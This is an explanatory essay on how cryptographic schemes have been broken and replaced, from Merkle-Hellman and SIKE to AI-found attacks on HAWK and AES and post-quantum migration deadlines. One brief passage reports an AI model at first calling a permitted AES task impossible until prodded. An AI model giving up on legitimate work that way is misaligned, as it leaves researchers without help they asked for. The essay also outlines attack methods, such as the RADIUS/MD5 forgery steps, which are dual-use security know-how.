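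In 1982 Adi Shamir showed that an attacker can use any pair of numbers that turns the public list into an easy one, not just the user's 13 and 31. Whether a pair works depends on its ratio, which here is 13/31, or about 0.419. Because the early private numbers are small, this ratio must lie just above fractions with denominators 24, 5 and 22 (here 10/24, 2/5 and 9/22). Few ranges of values satisfy all these conditions, and Shamir found an efficient way to locate them.

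In the example, 21/50 is close enough. Multiplying each number in the public list by 21 and taking the remainder after division by 50 gives 4, 5, 12, 23, another easy list. The same steps turn the ciphertext 59 into 39, which is 4 + 12 + 23, so the attacker reads 1011 without learning the user's key. The general puzzle is still hard, but the disguised lists were a special case. Merkle and Hellman had also proposed applying the disguise several times, and Ernest Brickell broke that version in 1984.

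### Rainbow's extra layer

Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, lasted 17 years before it was broken. Its public key is a set of equations with many unknowns, some multiplied together, and a signature is a solution. The signer knows a change of variables that makes the equations easy to solve. Suppose one equation becomes xy + x² + y = 17. No term multiplies y by itself, so the signer can pick x = 3, which leaves 4y + 9 = 17, and solve for y = 2.

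Rainbow's designers arranged the equations in two layers to make keys and signatures smaller. In February 2022 Ward Beullens exploited this layering to recover a secret key of the smallest proposed size in a weekend on a laptop. His attack did not break the older, simpler scheme that Rainbow was based on.

### What SIKE published besides the public key

SIKE, a method for agreeing on a secret key, had some of the smallest public keys in NIST's post-quantum competition. It was a version of SIDH, a 2011 protocol that uses a huge network of elliptic curves linked by mathematical maps called isogenies. Two parties start at the same public curve. Each takes a secret walk through the network and publishes the curve where it ends. Each then repeats their own walk from the other's published curve, and both arrive at the same curve.

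Directions that make sense on the starting curve mean nothing on another one. Alice and Bob therefore each also publish where their walk sends two agreed points, so that the other can translate the directions. In SIKEp434, the smallest proposed version, Bob's walk has 137 steps and about 10^65 possible routes. Nobody knows a fast way to find the route from the two curves alone, but the published points provide more information.

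Researchers had warned about these points. From 2017, Christophe Petit and others used them to break variants of SIDH with unusual settings. Their methods didn't work on SIKE's settings, and in July 2022 NIST kept SIKE for a fourth round of evaluation. Later that month, Castryck and Decru's *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* broke SIKE using a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997.

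The attacker guesses the first step or two of Bob's walk, then joins Bob's final curve and a curve the attacker constructs into a two-dimensional surface. The attacker applies a chain of up to about 200 transformations to this surface, using Bob's published points to choose them. Kani's theorem implies that if the guess is right, the surface splits into two curves at the end. Castryck and Decru estimate that for SIKEp434, a wrong guess would produce a split with probability below one in 10^129.

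The attacker can therefore recover the walk in pieces, confirming the first few steps before moving on to the next few. By their formula, this takes about 300 tests for SIKEp434. Allied codebreakers likewise found Enigma's rotor setting before dealing with its plugboard.

The theorem applies only if the size of the remaining part of Bob's walk and the size of a second map add up to the right power of two. If three steps remain, their size is 3³ = 27, so the attacker needs a map of size 5 to reach 32. SIKE's public starting curve has an unusual symmetry that makes such a map easy to build when its size has the form u² + 4v², as 5 = 1² + 4 × 1² does. If the required size doesn't have this form, the attacker can adjust the number of steps.

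| Version | Time to recover a key on one processor core |
|---|---|
| SIKEp434 | 62 minutes |
| SIKEp503 | 2 hours 19 minutes |
| SIKEp610 | 8 hours 15 minutes |
| SIKEp751 | 20 hours 37 minutes |

The last version was meant to meet NIST's highest security level, so longer keys would not have fixed the problem. Damien Robert soon extended the attack to any starting curve, which ruled out changing the curve as a possible fix.

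Kani's theorem, which the attack relied on, was already 14 years old when SIDH appeared. David Jao, who co-invented SIDH, said afterward that someone could have noticed the attack at any time, and that many cryptographers, himself included, didn't know enough of the relevant mathematics. Few of the people who knew the theorem were studying SIKE. Progress was quick once the idea began to circulate, and just before posting their paper, Castryck and Decru learned that Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale were pursuing something similar.

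### HAWK and sixty hours of machine work

HAWK was a candidate in a later NIST search for post-quantum signature schemes. It had passed two rounds of expert review over two years when, in July 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack.

HAWK uses a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. In two dimensions, the steps (1, 0) and (0, 1) reach every point with whole-number coordinates. The steps (3, 2) and (4, 3) reach the same points, but less conveniently. HAWK's public key gives the lengths of inconvenient steps like these and the angles between them, and the private key shows how they fit into the simple grid. Working out the private key from the public key is easy in two dimensions but very hard in hundreds.

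Mythos found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited, a way of moving the lattice so that it lands exactly on itself, as a square grid does after a quarter turn. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would allow an attack but hadn't determined whether an attacker could find one. The symmetry makes the hardest part of the attack about half as large.

For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had offered as a challenge, the expected number of operations needed to break it fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The demonstration ran for a few hours. The larger versions meant for use remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore their security but weaken the main reason to choose HAWK, which was that it was small and fast.

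Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One rejected the key idea as infeasible, and another found a way to make it work. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly advised on how to organize the work.

Anthropic has an interest in making its model look capable, but anyone can check this claim by running the attack on HAWK-256. The company told HAWK's designers about it in June. According to Qtonic Quantum, the designers withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the public announcement, having had weeks to study the attack in private.

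No deployed system was at risk, and NIST's review exists to find such flaws before deployment. The attack should still worry reviewers because it used no fundamentally new mathematics. It applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, so a human specialist could have found it during those two years.

### The lattice papers of November 2026

ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum standards for key agreement and signatures, also rely on lattices, but the attack on HAWK doesn't affect them. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on lattice problems, with results found by an internal version of Claude. One of the papers directly concerned these standards. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that ML-KEM already protects about 70 percent of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, usually together with an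 older method.

An ML-KEM public key hides a secret list of numbers in slightly wrong equations. If the secret is x = 2 and y = 5, the key might include 3x + 4y = 27, though the correct total is 26. Without the errors, anyone could find the secret by combining equations to eliminate one unknown at a time. But combining equations also combines their errors, and with hundreds of unknowns, the errors grow too large for this method to work.

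The numbers that multiply the secret form a large table. Completely random tables would make keys very long, so the designers used blocks in which each row determines the next. The last number in a row moves to the front and changes sign, so 3, 1, 4, 2 becomes −2, 3, 1, 4. A block with 256 rows then takes 256 numbers to describe instead of 65,536. Cryptographers call the resulting lattices "structured."

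This regularity might help an attacker. Daniel J. Bernstein's cr.yp.to blog (2026) quotes the designers of Kyber, which became ML-KEM, as writing that the best known attacks don't use it. Anthropic's paper describes a quantum algorithm that uses it.

The algorithm has an advantage only when the blocks are large enough. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says that, for a fixed number of blocks, its running time grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of log n, where n is the block size. The table compares an imaginary old attack that takes 2^n steps with an imaginary new one that takes n^(20 log₂ n).

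| n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^1,280 |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 2^2,000 |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 | 2^2,880 |
| 65,536 | 2^65,536 | 2^5,120 |

The new attack is far slower than older ones at small sizes and far faster at large ones. ML-KEM and ML-DSA always use n = 256 and reach higher security levels by adding blocks, so they never get near the sizes where the attack would be faster. The Cryptography Incident Review Group says that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break their smallest versions. (NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives this figure as a number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, but the group was counting operations.) At the sizes in use, the attack needs more computation than older ones, so it isn't even a theoretical break of the two standards.

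The other three papers were more reassuring. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* explains that they show how solving one lattice problem helps solve another, and refine estimates of how well existing techniques work. Results of the first kind can support a cipher's security by showing that breaking it would also solve a problem researchers believe is hard. According to the review group, the supporting results concern unstructured lattices, which have no repeated rows. Anthropic also reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack using an ordinary computer on either structured or unstructured ones.

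### How much should the result worry anyone?

In *Now It Can Be Told*, written just before the papers came out, Aaronson (2026) argued that NIST should have accepted longer keys in exchange for less structure, and he recalled raising this objection when NIST chose the schemes in 2022. He also wrote that some of the main post-quantum schemes "are not really 'post-quantum' at all." That claim is too strong for the key sizes people use, and he acknowledged that the attack was impractical. But his warning about structure was sound, and he was right that researchers often improve an algorithm's efficiency after its discovery.

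The review group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, also expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they will ever threaten the standards. It recommended continuing the switch to post-quantum cryptography, using the highest practical security level, and combining schemes that depend on different mathematics. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises users of the standards to do nothing for now, because a hurried change could introduce a mistake. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) estimates that the attack would take longer than the life of the galaxy. Anthropic agreed that nothing in use was in danger, but The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the company had less long-term confidence in structured lattices than before.

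The result may also be wrong. Anthropic published computer-checkable versions of its proofs, but Martin notes that only AI models had compared the formal statements with the claims in the papers, and no human mathematician had independently checked the proofs. In July 2026 Daniel Simon claimed an even stronger quantum attack on lattice problems. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) records that three researchers proved in August that his algorithm could not work.

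In October, OpenAI announced that an AI system had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain problems are. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) used ChatGPT to derive an attack on structured lattices for ordinary computers. The attack depends on a theorem from OpenAI's work, and Smart does not claim that it is practical. Independent review of OpenAI's proof was still under way in late October, when Popular AI (2026) described the proof in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*

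### How often do reviewed schemes fail?

Famous failures don't show how common failure is. In 2023 Bernstein found that nearly half of the 69 schemes that entered the first round of NIST's post-quantum competition in 2017 had been broken. About a quarter of the 48 schemes still unbroken at the end of that round failed later. More than a third of the schemes that NIST's experts selected for the second round failed. He counted a scheme as broken if attacks had brought it below NIST's minimum security level, so some of the broken schemes might have survived with longer keys.

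Schemes that survived the first round were therefore less likely to be broken later, but those NIST selected seem to have fared no better than the other survivors. One possible reason is that NIST also valued speed and small keys, which designers often get by adding structure. Another is that more people attack the selected schemes, so flaws in rejected ones may go unnoticed. There are too few schemes to tell these explanations apart.

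Schemes continued to fail in the later rounds, including Rainbow, one of seven finalists, and SIKE, one of four schemes that NIST kept for the fourth round. These failures were among proposals, which few people depended on, so they overstate the risk for schemes that became standards.

### Why RSA, elliptic curves and AES have lasted

RSA has survived since 1977, though with much longer keys. That year its inventors published a message encrypted with a 129-digit number, and Ronald Rivest estimated that factoring it would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers factored it in 1994, mainly because mathematicians had found better methods. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number using about 2,700 years of processor time. Keys now usually have at least 617 digits. Each advance weakened RSA, but users could see the progress and switch to longer keys in time.

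Cryptographers first proposed using elliptic curves in 1985. In the 1990s they found fast attacks on a few special families of curves, which the standards avoid. For a well-chosen 256-bit curve, the best established attack on an ordinary computer still takes about 2^128 operations. A preprint cited by Smart may now pose a theoretical challenge, because it applies the theorem behind his attack on lattices to the elliptic-curve problem. A large quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic curves with a method known since 1994.

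AES has an even better record. Cryptographers have studied it since 1998, and the best published attack on its full 128-bit version is only about four times faster than brute force. Anthropic also tried Mythos on the seven-round version. The model's first response was that the task was impossible, and the researcher had to tell it several times to keep looking for new ideas. It then worked for three days with almost no human help.

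The previous best attack prepared a large table and had to try 256 values of one unknown for every lookup. Mythos found a way to compute a fingerprint that is the same for all 256 values, so the attacker no longer has to guess. Together with other savings, this made the attack 200 to 800 times faster, improving by about 8 to 10 bits on a record that had stood since 2013. The attack still takes far too much computation to run, so two researchers spent nearly a month checking the argument.

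LEA, an international standard cipher for small devices, is less familiar than AES and did worse. It has 24 rounds, and the best previous attack on 13 of them needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts. Anthropic reports that Mythos found a 13-round attack that needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts and runs in about an hour on a desktop computer. The company hasn't published the details, and the full cipher remains unbroken. A similar method improved attacks on LEA far more than attacks on AES, as we would expect if human experts had left fewer easy improvements to find in AES, the cipher they studied most.

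### What predicts survival

A system's age alone is a weak guide to its security. When Rainbow was broken in 2022, it was older than RSA was when cryptographers already considered RSA well tested. We also single out RSA and AES as examples of long-lived systems because they survived, so their ages partly reflect selection. But more people have had time to try to break an older system, and each new method of attack gives them another chance.

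The number and variety of attackers seems to matter more than years of scrutiny. RSA depends on factoring, which interested mathematicians long before 1977, and anyone who broke AES would become famous. A fairly small community studied SIKE for 11 years, but breaking it took a few weeks of work by someone who knew Kani's theorem. A language model that has read widely in many fields could supply some of this missing variety at low cost. The attack on HAWK is the best evidence so far that it can, although we can't infer from one success how many attempts failed.

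The third clue is the scheme's structure. In each of the broken schemes, and in the November result, attackers exploited structure that the designers had included for a practical reason.

| Scheme | What the attacker used | Why it was there |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle-Hellman | An easy list under the disguise | The owner needs it to decrypt |
| Rainbow | A second layer of equations | Smaller keys and signatures |
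| SIKE | The images of two points | Each side needs them to repeat its walk |
| HAWK | A symmetry of the lattice | The simple lattice makes signing fast |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA, at huge sizes only | Rows that determine one another | Shorter keys |

Public-key schemes can't avoid mathematical structure completely, because the owner of the private key needs a shortcut that nobody else can find. AES needs no such shortcut, so its designers could scramble the data as thoroughly as they liked and add rounds as a safety margin. RSA and elliptic curves have a lot of structure and have survived, so structure makes failure more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The safest choice is usually the scheme with the least structure beyond what its job requires, even if its keys are longer.

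Years are also a poor measure of how much effort attackers have made. The Cryptography Incident Review Group therefore asked AI companies to report which systems their models failed to break and how much work they put into each, as well as which systems they broke. A report that a company had spent $100,000 on computation without finding a weakness in a scheme would be stronger evidence of its security than another year without published attacks.

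## How long does a break take to arrive, and why do broken systems stay in use?

The table compares nine of the systems described so far. "Warning" is the number of years from the first published weakness to the practical break, and "exposure" is the number from that break to retirement, or to 2026 if people still use the system.

| System | Deployed | First published weakness | Practical break | Retired | Warning | Exposure |
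|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigma with plugboard | 1930 | 1967 | 1932 | 1945 | None | 13 |
| DES | 1977 | 1977 | 1998 | 2005 | 21 | 7 |
| A5/1 | 1991 | 1994 | 2008 | Still in use | 14 | 18 so far |
| CSS (DVDs) | 1996 | 1999 | 1999 | Still in use | 0 | 27 so far |
| MIFARE Classic | 1994 | 2007 | 2008 | Still in use | 1 | 18 so far |
| WEP | 1997 | 2000 | 2001 | 2010 | 1 | 9 |
| MD5 | 1992 | 1993 | 2004 | Still in use | 11 | 22 so far |
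| SHA-1 | 1995 | 2005 | 2017 | 2030 (planned) | 12 | 13 (planned) |
| SIKE | 2017 | 2022 | 2022 | 2022 | 0 | 0 |

The time from deployment to practical break ranges from 2 years for Enigma to 22 for SHA-1, with a median of 12. Users of DES, A5/1, MD5 and SHA-1 had more than a decade of warning, because outsiders knew the designs and the first attacks were incomplete or too expensive. Users of CSS and MIFARE Classic had little or none, because outsiders broke those ciphers within a year of extracting them. SIKE's design was public, but its break also came with little or no warning.

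Several dates are open to dispute. DES had 8 years of warning instead of 21 if its first weakness was Biham and Shamir's attack of 1990 and not its short key. A5/1 had 6 years if we count it as broken in 2000, when Biryukov and colleagues described an affordable attack. MD5 had 15 years if we don't count it as broken until the forged certificate of 2008. SIKE never became a standard, so its first date is when it entered NIST's competition.

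The retirement dates are the least certain, because users rarely all stop at once. NIST withdrew DES as a standard in 2005. The WEP date is the payment card industry's deadline for shops, and some home networks kept using WEP after that.

### What the dates leave out

Enigma is the only system in the table whose secret break later became public in detail. For the others, the practical break listed is the earliest one we know about. Whoever forged the signature on the Flame spyware had an unpublished attack on MD5, so an intelligence agency may also have broken other systems years before the known breaks.

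The table also contains only systems that failed, so it omits RSA, AES and SHA-2. Suppose engineers deploy five ciphers. Three break after 4, 10 and 12 years, and two are still unbroken after 25. The broken ones lasted less than 9 years on average. But the five ciphers had a combined 76 years of service, with about one break every 25 years. That second calculation makes the crude assumption that the risk is the same every year, but ignoring the unbroken ciphers is worse.

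A system may also go unbroken for a long time because nobody has examined it closely. MIFARE Classic went 13 years without a published weakness mostly because it took that long for someone to put the chip under a microscope.

### Other people's tallies

The best-known tally of this kind, Aurora's *Lifetimes of popular cryptographic hashes*, follows 11 hash functions and families from 1990 to 2017 and gives each a status for every year, from "under peer review" to "collision found." Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues broke three of them, MD5, RIPEMD and HAVAL-128, in 2004, so those breaks are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Aurora recommends that anyone who uses hashes to identify data from untrusted people plan to change functions every few years.

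She also made a joke table of how people react. When researchers find a serious weakness, experts consider a full break inevitable, while amateurs point out that nobody has found a collision. Once someone finds one, the amateurs argue that only second preimages matter. Defenders of SHA-1 made both arguments seriously.

In *BLAKE2*, a discussion on a cryptography mailing list, one contributor suggested assuming that a hash function lasts at most about 15 years. Three years of public testing would leave 12 years of use, compared with 22 for a block cipher. When someone objected that SHA-0, the predecessor of SHA-1, had lasted about a month, the contributor replied that he was counting only "the best of the best." SHA-2 is now 25 years old and unbroken, so the 15-year limit was too pessimistic for the most important function it applied to.

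Experts' impressions at the time were also unreliable. Mironov wrote in *Hash functions* (2005) that until 2004 it had been defensible to treat MD5 and SHA-1 as black boxes, because both seemed to have stood the test of time. By 2004, a weakness in MD5 had been public for 11 of the algorithm's 12 years.

### The 40 quadrillion years

Gardner (1977) introduced RSA to the readers of *Scientific American* in a column titled *A new kind of cipher that would take millions of years to break*. The column included a message encrypted with a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129. The often-quoted forecast of 40 quadrillion years was actually for a 125-digit number, according to *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, by Atkins, Graff and colleagues. Rivest had assumed a machine that could multiply two such numbers and take the remainder a billion times a second.

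At that speed, 40 quadrillion years is about 1.3 × 10^33 multiplications. Rivest couldn't remember how he got his estimate. The fastest method with a published analysis probably needed about 4√p multiplications, where p is the smaller prime. For a 63-digit prime, that is at most 1.3 × 10^32. Atkins and colleagues suspect that Rivest based his estimate on this method and miscounted a zero, in which case he should have said 4 quadrillion years.

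The extra zero hardly mattered compared with later improvements in factoring methods. One later method would have had a fair chance of factoring the full 129-digit number in two months on Rivest's imaginary machine, which is 240 quadrillion times faster than he estimated.

The team used another method, the quadratic sieve, which looks for two different squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the number being factored. For example, when divided by 1,649, 41² and 43² leave remainders of 32 and 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². Since 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114, 114² and 80² leave the same remainder. The difference between 114 and 80 is 34, which shares the factor 17 with 1,649, and the other factor is 97.

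To factor RSA-129, about 600 volunteers used more than 1,600 machines to collect most of the 8.4 million useful remainders in under 220 days. A parallel computer then spent 45 hours finding combinations that made squares. Each combination has an even chance of revealing the factors, and the fourth one succeeded on 2 April 1994.

The team's short-range forecasts were much better than Rivest's. Researchers had used the time needed to factor a 116-digit number to predict that a 120-digit number would take 950 units of computing time, and it took 825. Extrapolating from 120 digits to 129 gave 4,200 units, and the real figure was between 4,000 and 6,000. Both forecasts were for the same method applied to a larger number. Atkins and colleagues warned against a firm prediction for 512-bit numbers because a newer method was already overtaking theirs. Other researchers used the newer method to factor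 a 512-bit number in 1999.

Diffie and Hellman's forecast for DES proved accurate because it depended only on chips getting cheaper. Walker's forecast of the cost of breaking SHA-1 was too high, partly because the attacks improved.

### Shor's algorithm

The year RSA-129 was factored, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor efficiently. To factor 15 by his method, we can use the powers of 7. Divided by 15, they leave remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the period is 4. Halfway through the period, 7² leaves 4, and 4² is 16, which leaves 1. So 4² and 1² leave the same remainder, as in the quadratic sieve, and 4 − 1 and 4 + 1 give the factors 3 and 5. For a real RSA key, the period is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a quantum computer could find it quickly.

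Nobody has used Shor's algorithm against a real key in the thirty-two years since it was published. *Practical Challenges in Executing Shor's Algorithm on Existing Quantum Platforms* (2025) reports tests on one of IBM's public quantum computers that factored only tiny numbers such as 15 and 21, which much smaller machines had factored two decades earlier. The main obstacle is error. Factoring a 2,048-bit key takes billions of consecutive operations without a mistake, but a machine without error correction can perform only thousands.

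Estimates of the quantum computer needed to break 2048-bit RSA have fallen much faster than hardware has improved. One often-cited study put it at about 20 million qubits running for 8 hours. Craig Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) lowered this to less than a million qubits running for less than a week. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (March 2026) gave about 102,000 qubits made from single atoms, or 67,000 if the computation runs more slowly. For a 256-bit elliptic curve, it gave 26,000.

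*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, October 2026) gives a still lower estimate of 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days, or 21,188 qubits if the attacker can wait about 8 days. The 3.14 days covers an average of 9.6 runs of 7.84 hours each. Cat qubits rarely flip between 0 and 1, so correcting their errors takes fewer qubits. But the design assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years between flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If the time is only an hour, the attack needs about 45,000 qubits instead of 22,593. Nine of the ten researchers work for Alice & Bob, a company that makes cat qubits.

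*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) compares only estimates that make similar assumptions about the hardware. It notes that a smaller machine with more demanding parts may be harder to build than a larger one with ordinary parts. This is a fair reason not to read the estimates as a countdown. Still, one new paper can lower an estimate by a factor of ten, so a migration plan can't safely depend on the current figure.

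Pappalardo and colleagues propose a useful early test for quantum computers: breaking Diffie-Hellman with the 512-bit primes that Logjam exploited. Ordinary computers can already do this, but a quantum computer would have to run every part of the full attack to do it. The researchers estimate that it would need about 6,700 qubits and 21 minutes.

### Deadlines for a machine that doesn't exist

An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a quantum computer can break the encryption. Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 20 years and needs 5 years to change its systems. Records it sends just before the change must stay secret until year 25, so the hospital is already late if such a computer arrives before then.

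The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order from June, gives this as a reason for faster migration. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the order as moving the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, but its deadlines apply only to the most valuable and sensitive civilian systems, and it allows an extra year for signatures.

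| Who set it | What must happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | New purchases for national security systems use quantum-resistant methods | 1 January 2027 |
| Google | It finishes its own switch | 2029 |
| White House | The most important federal systems switch key agreement | End of 2030 |
| White House | The same systems switch signatures | End of 2031 |
| UK's National Cyber Security Centre | Large organizations finish the switch, with a plan by 2028 | 2035 |

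NIST too has a proposed timetable, which would discourage RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 and forbid them after 2035 (slides by Regenscheid, 2026). The proposal first appeared in November 2024, and NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page still listed it as a draft in August 2026.

Estimates of how far the switch to post-quantum encryption has gone depend on what people count. Most traffic over Cloudflare's network already uses it, but Information Age mentions an Australian project that found about a quarter of tested systems still used only the old methods, and another survey that found 60 percent of systems had yet to be upgraded. A few browser makers and large websites can switch most web traffic with a software update, while thousands of smaller organizations each have to find and change their own systems.

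### Hardware that nobody can update

The cipher in a MIFARE Classic card is built into the chip's wiring, so a transit operator can't update it and has to replace the cards, and often the readers too. Replacing only some of the cards doesn't help much, since a gate that still accepts old cards also accepts clones of them.

Phone networks have the same problem with A5/1. Customers replace phones every few years, but 2G radios are also in meters, alarms and cars. The European Union has required automatic emergency calling in new car models since 2018, and the original systems call over 2G or 3G networks. Those cars may be on the road into the 2030s, so closing the 2G network also creates a safety risk.

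Buyers could repeat the mistake with quantum-resistant cryptography. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the NSA warned in December 2026 that the parts a device uses to check its own software are especially hard to update. A device bought with the wrong parts may need new hardware later.

### RC4 and the fear of locking people out

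RC4 stayed in TLS for more than a decade after a 2001 attack on it broke WEP, because TLS used RC4 differently and the attack didn't apply. Many websites switched to RC4 to avoid attacks on CBC mode. In 2013 researchers showed that biases in RC4's output could reveal a login cookie encrypted many times. The Internet Engineering Task Force banned RC4 from TLS in 2015, and the main browsers dropped it in 2016. Until then, a website that turned RC4 off risked losing visitors whose software supported nothing better.

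Windows kept using RC4 longer, in Kerberos, the protocol that lets people on office networks log in once and then reach many services. Microsoft chose RC4 for Kerberos in Windows 2000 because it worked with the password hashes that companies already stored, so nobody had to reset a password. Anyone with an ordinary account can request a ticket encrypted with a service's password and then guess that password offline. Guessing is easy with RC4 tickets mainly because Windows derives their key from the password with a single fast hash.

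In September 2025 the US senator Ron Wyden blamed Windows' default support for RC4, an old encryption method, for helping criminals attack the hospital chain Ascension. Microsoft replied that RC4 made up less than 0.1 percent of its traffic, but that turning it off completely would break many customers' systems. Keeping it on for those customers also left it available to attackers on other networks. In December Microsoft announced that Windows servers would stop using RC4 by default in mid-2026.

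### WEP and the TJX card theft

When encryption fails, the company that chose it doesn't always bear the losses. Thieves broke into the network of the American retailer TJX in July 2005. The Associated Press's *Wireless Systems Faulted in TJX Theft* (2007) reports that they intercepted customer data sent over the wireless networks of two Marshalls stores near Miami. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *PIPEDA Report of Findings #2007-389* (2007) reports that the breach affected about 45 million payment cards in five countries and territories.

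TJX's stores were using WEP, and programs that could crack it had been public for nearly four years. According to eWeek, the IEEE, which maintains the Wi-Fi standard, had recommended in June 2003 that WEP users move to WPA. TJX decided to switch in September 2005, two months after the break-in, and finished in January 2007, the month it announced the theft.

TJX would have had to pay for the upgrade, while customers and their banks would bear much of the harm from stolen cards. The investigators didn't analyze the company's motives, so we can't be sure this explains the delay. They did find that the risk was foreseeable and that the company had "relied on a weak encryption protocol" (quoted in CU Times, 2007). They also criticized TJX for keeping card data too long and monitoring its systems poorly, so better Wi-Fi encryption might only have forced the thieves to find another way in.

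TJX later covered some of the banks' costs by paying them tens of millions of dollars in settlements. The card industry then gave other shops a reason to stop using WEP by forbidding it after June 2010.

### MD5 in RADIUS

RADIUS is a protocol from 1991 that routers, firewalls and internet providers use to check logins. A device sends the user's name and password, along with a random number, to a central server, which replies "accept" or "reject." To prove that the reply is genuine, the server adds an MD5 hash computed from the reply, the random number and a secret that it shares with the device.

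A collision was known to be possible from 2004, but nobody had shown how to use one here. In 2023 the lead developer of the most popular RADIUS software wrote in a draft standard that it was "a testament to the design of RADIUS" that no attack on these hashes beat brute force. A year later, Goldberg, Haller and colleagues, in *RADIUS/UDP Considered Harmful*, described one:

1. The attacker, who controls part of the network between the device and the server, tries to log in with a wrong password and intercepts the request.
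2. The attacker predicts how the server's "reject" will begin, writes the beginning of a forged "accept," and computes a chosen-prefix collision between the two.
3. The attacker hides one half of the collision in a field of the request that the server must copy into its reply.
4. The server sends its "reject" with a valid hash. The attacker replaces it with the "accept," containing the other half of the collision, and keeps the hash.

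The attacker never learns the shared secret. MD5 processes it after the colliding blocks, so adding it to both messages doesn't undo the collision.

The collision takes about five minutes to compute, and the device has to keep waiting until the computation finishes. Goldberg and colleagues expect special hardware to be tens to hundreds of times faster. The attacker must also be inside the network, and the attack doesn't work against the login methods that most company Wi-Fi uses. Even so, the team notified 86 vendors. Traffic between a device and its RADIUS server almost always travelled without outer encryption.

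RADIUS already had an optional keyed checksum that would have stopped the forgery, but many products didn't require it. In slides, Goldberg (2024) blames a "perceived lack of urgency." In his remark, the developer had counted 19 years without an attack in the design's favor, although few cryptographers had studied the protocol. He accepted in the same draft that if someone found such an attack, the right response would be to abandon the old transport entirely.

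### Standards that take decades

NIST published AES in 2001 to replace DES, but it allowed federal agencies to encrypt new data with triple DES until the end of 2023. Triple DES applies DES three times and has a long enough key, but it keeps DES's 64-bit block. By the birthday estimate, two encrypted blocks are more likely than not to match after about 5 billion blocks, or 40 gigabytes. In CBC mode, a match reveals the XOR of two message blocks. In 2016 researchers used such matches to recover a login cookie from a long web connection.

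SHA-1 will take even longer to remove. NIST told agencies to stop using it for new signatures after 2013, but in 2022 it gave them until the end of 2030 to remove it completely. That deadline is 25 years after Wang's team published its attack. Removal takes this long partly because agencies buy certified products, which manufacturers need time to redesign and have retested. Many of the remaining uses, such as HMAC-SHA-1, are also not vulnerable to collisions. But suppliers can treat the 2030 deadline as permission to keep selling SHA-1 until then.

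### The case for waiting

People sometimes have good reason to delay a replacement, because it may be worse than the original. A company that had rushed to protect its traffic with SIKE alone would have given up a key that no existing computer could break for one that a single processor core could break in an hour. SIGCUM, an American teleprinter machine, was also designed in a hurry and was withdrawn as soon as it entered service.

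Many theoretical breaks also never harmed anyone. The best mathematical attacks on DES needed more data than a victim was likely to supply, and no one has found a practical preimage attack on MD5. Electric Coin Company's *Lessons From The History Of Attacks On Secure Hash Functions* reports that the developers of git, a program for tracking changes to software, believed a SHA-1 collision alone wouldn't endanger its users, though nobody had proved it.

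Whether it is reasonable to wait before replacing a broken system depends on what stops the attack. If the attacker only needs more computing power, as with DES and SHA-1, the price will probably fall, and users can estimate when to switch. If the attacker needs an impossible amount of data from the victim, the attack may never become practical. Waiting is least justified when the only obstacle is that nobody has yet applied a known flaw to a particular protocol, as was the case with RADIUS, because one group could do so without warning.

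The Cryptography Incident Review Group rejected using the lattice results of November 2026 as a reason to postpone the switch to post-quantum schemes, because RSA and elliptic curves would fall to a far smaller quantum computer. An expert cited in Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* recommends hybrid schemes. An attacker has to break every part of a correctly built hybrid, so adding a new method keeps the protection of the old one.

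### How browsers got rid of SHA-1 certificates

Websites stopped using SHA-1 certificates before anyone had published a collision. In November 2013 Microsoft announced that Windows would stop trusting them in 2017. In September 2014 Google said that Chrome would gradually mark sites with long-lasting SHA-1 certificates as less secure. Certification authorities agreed not to issue new ones from January 2016. Chrome and Firefox began rejecting them in January 2017, and Stevens and colleagues announced the first collision on 23 February.

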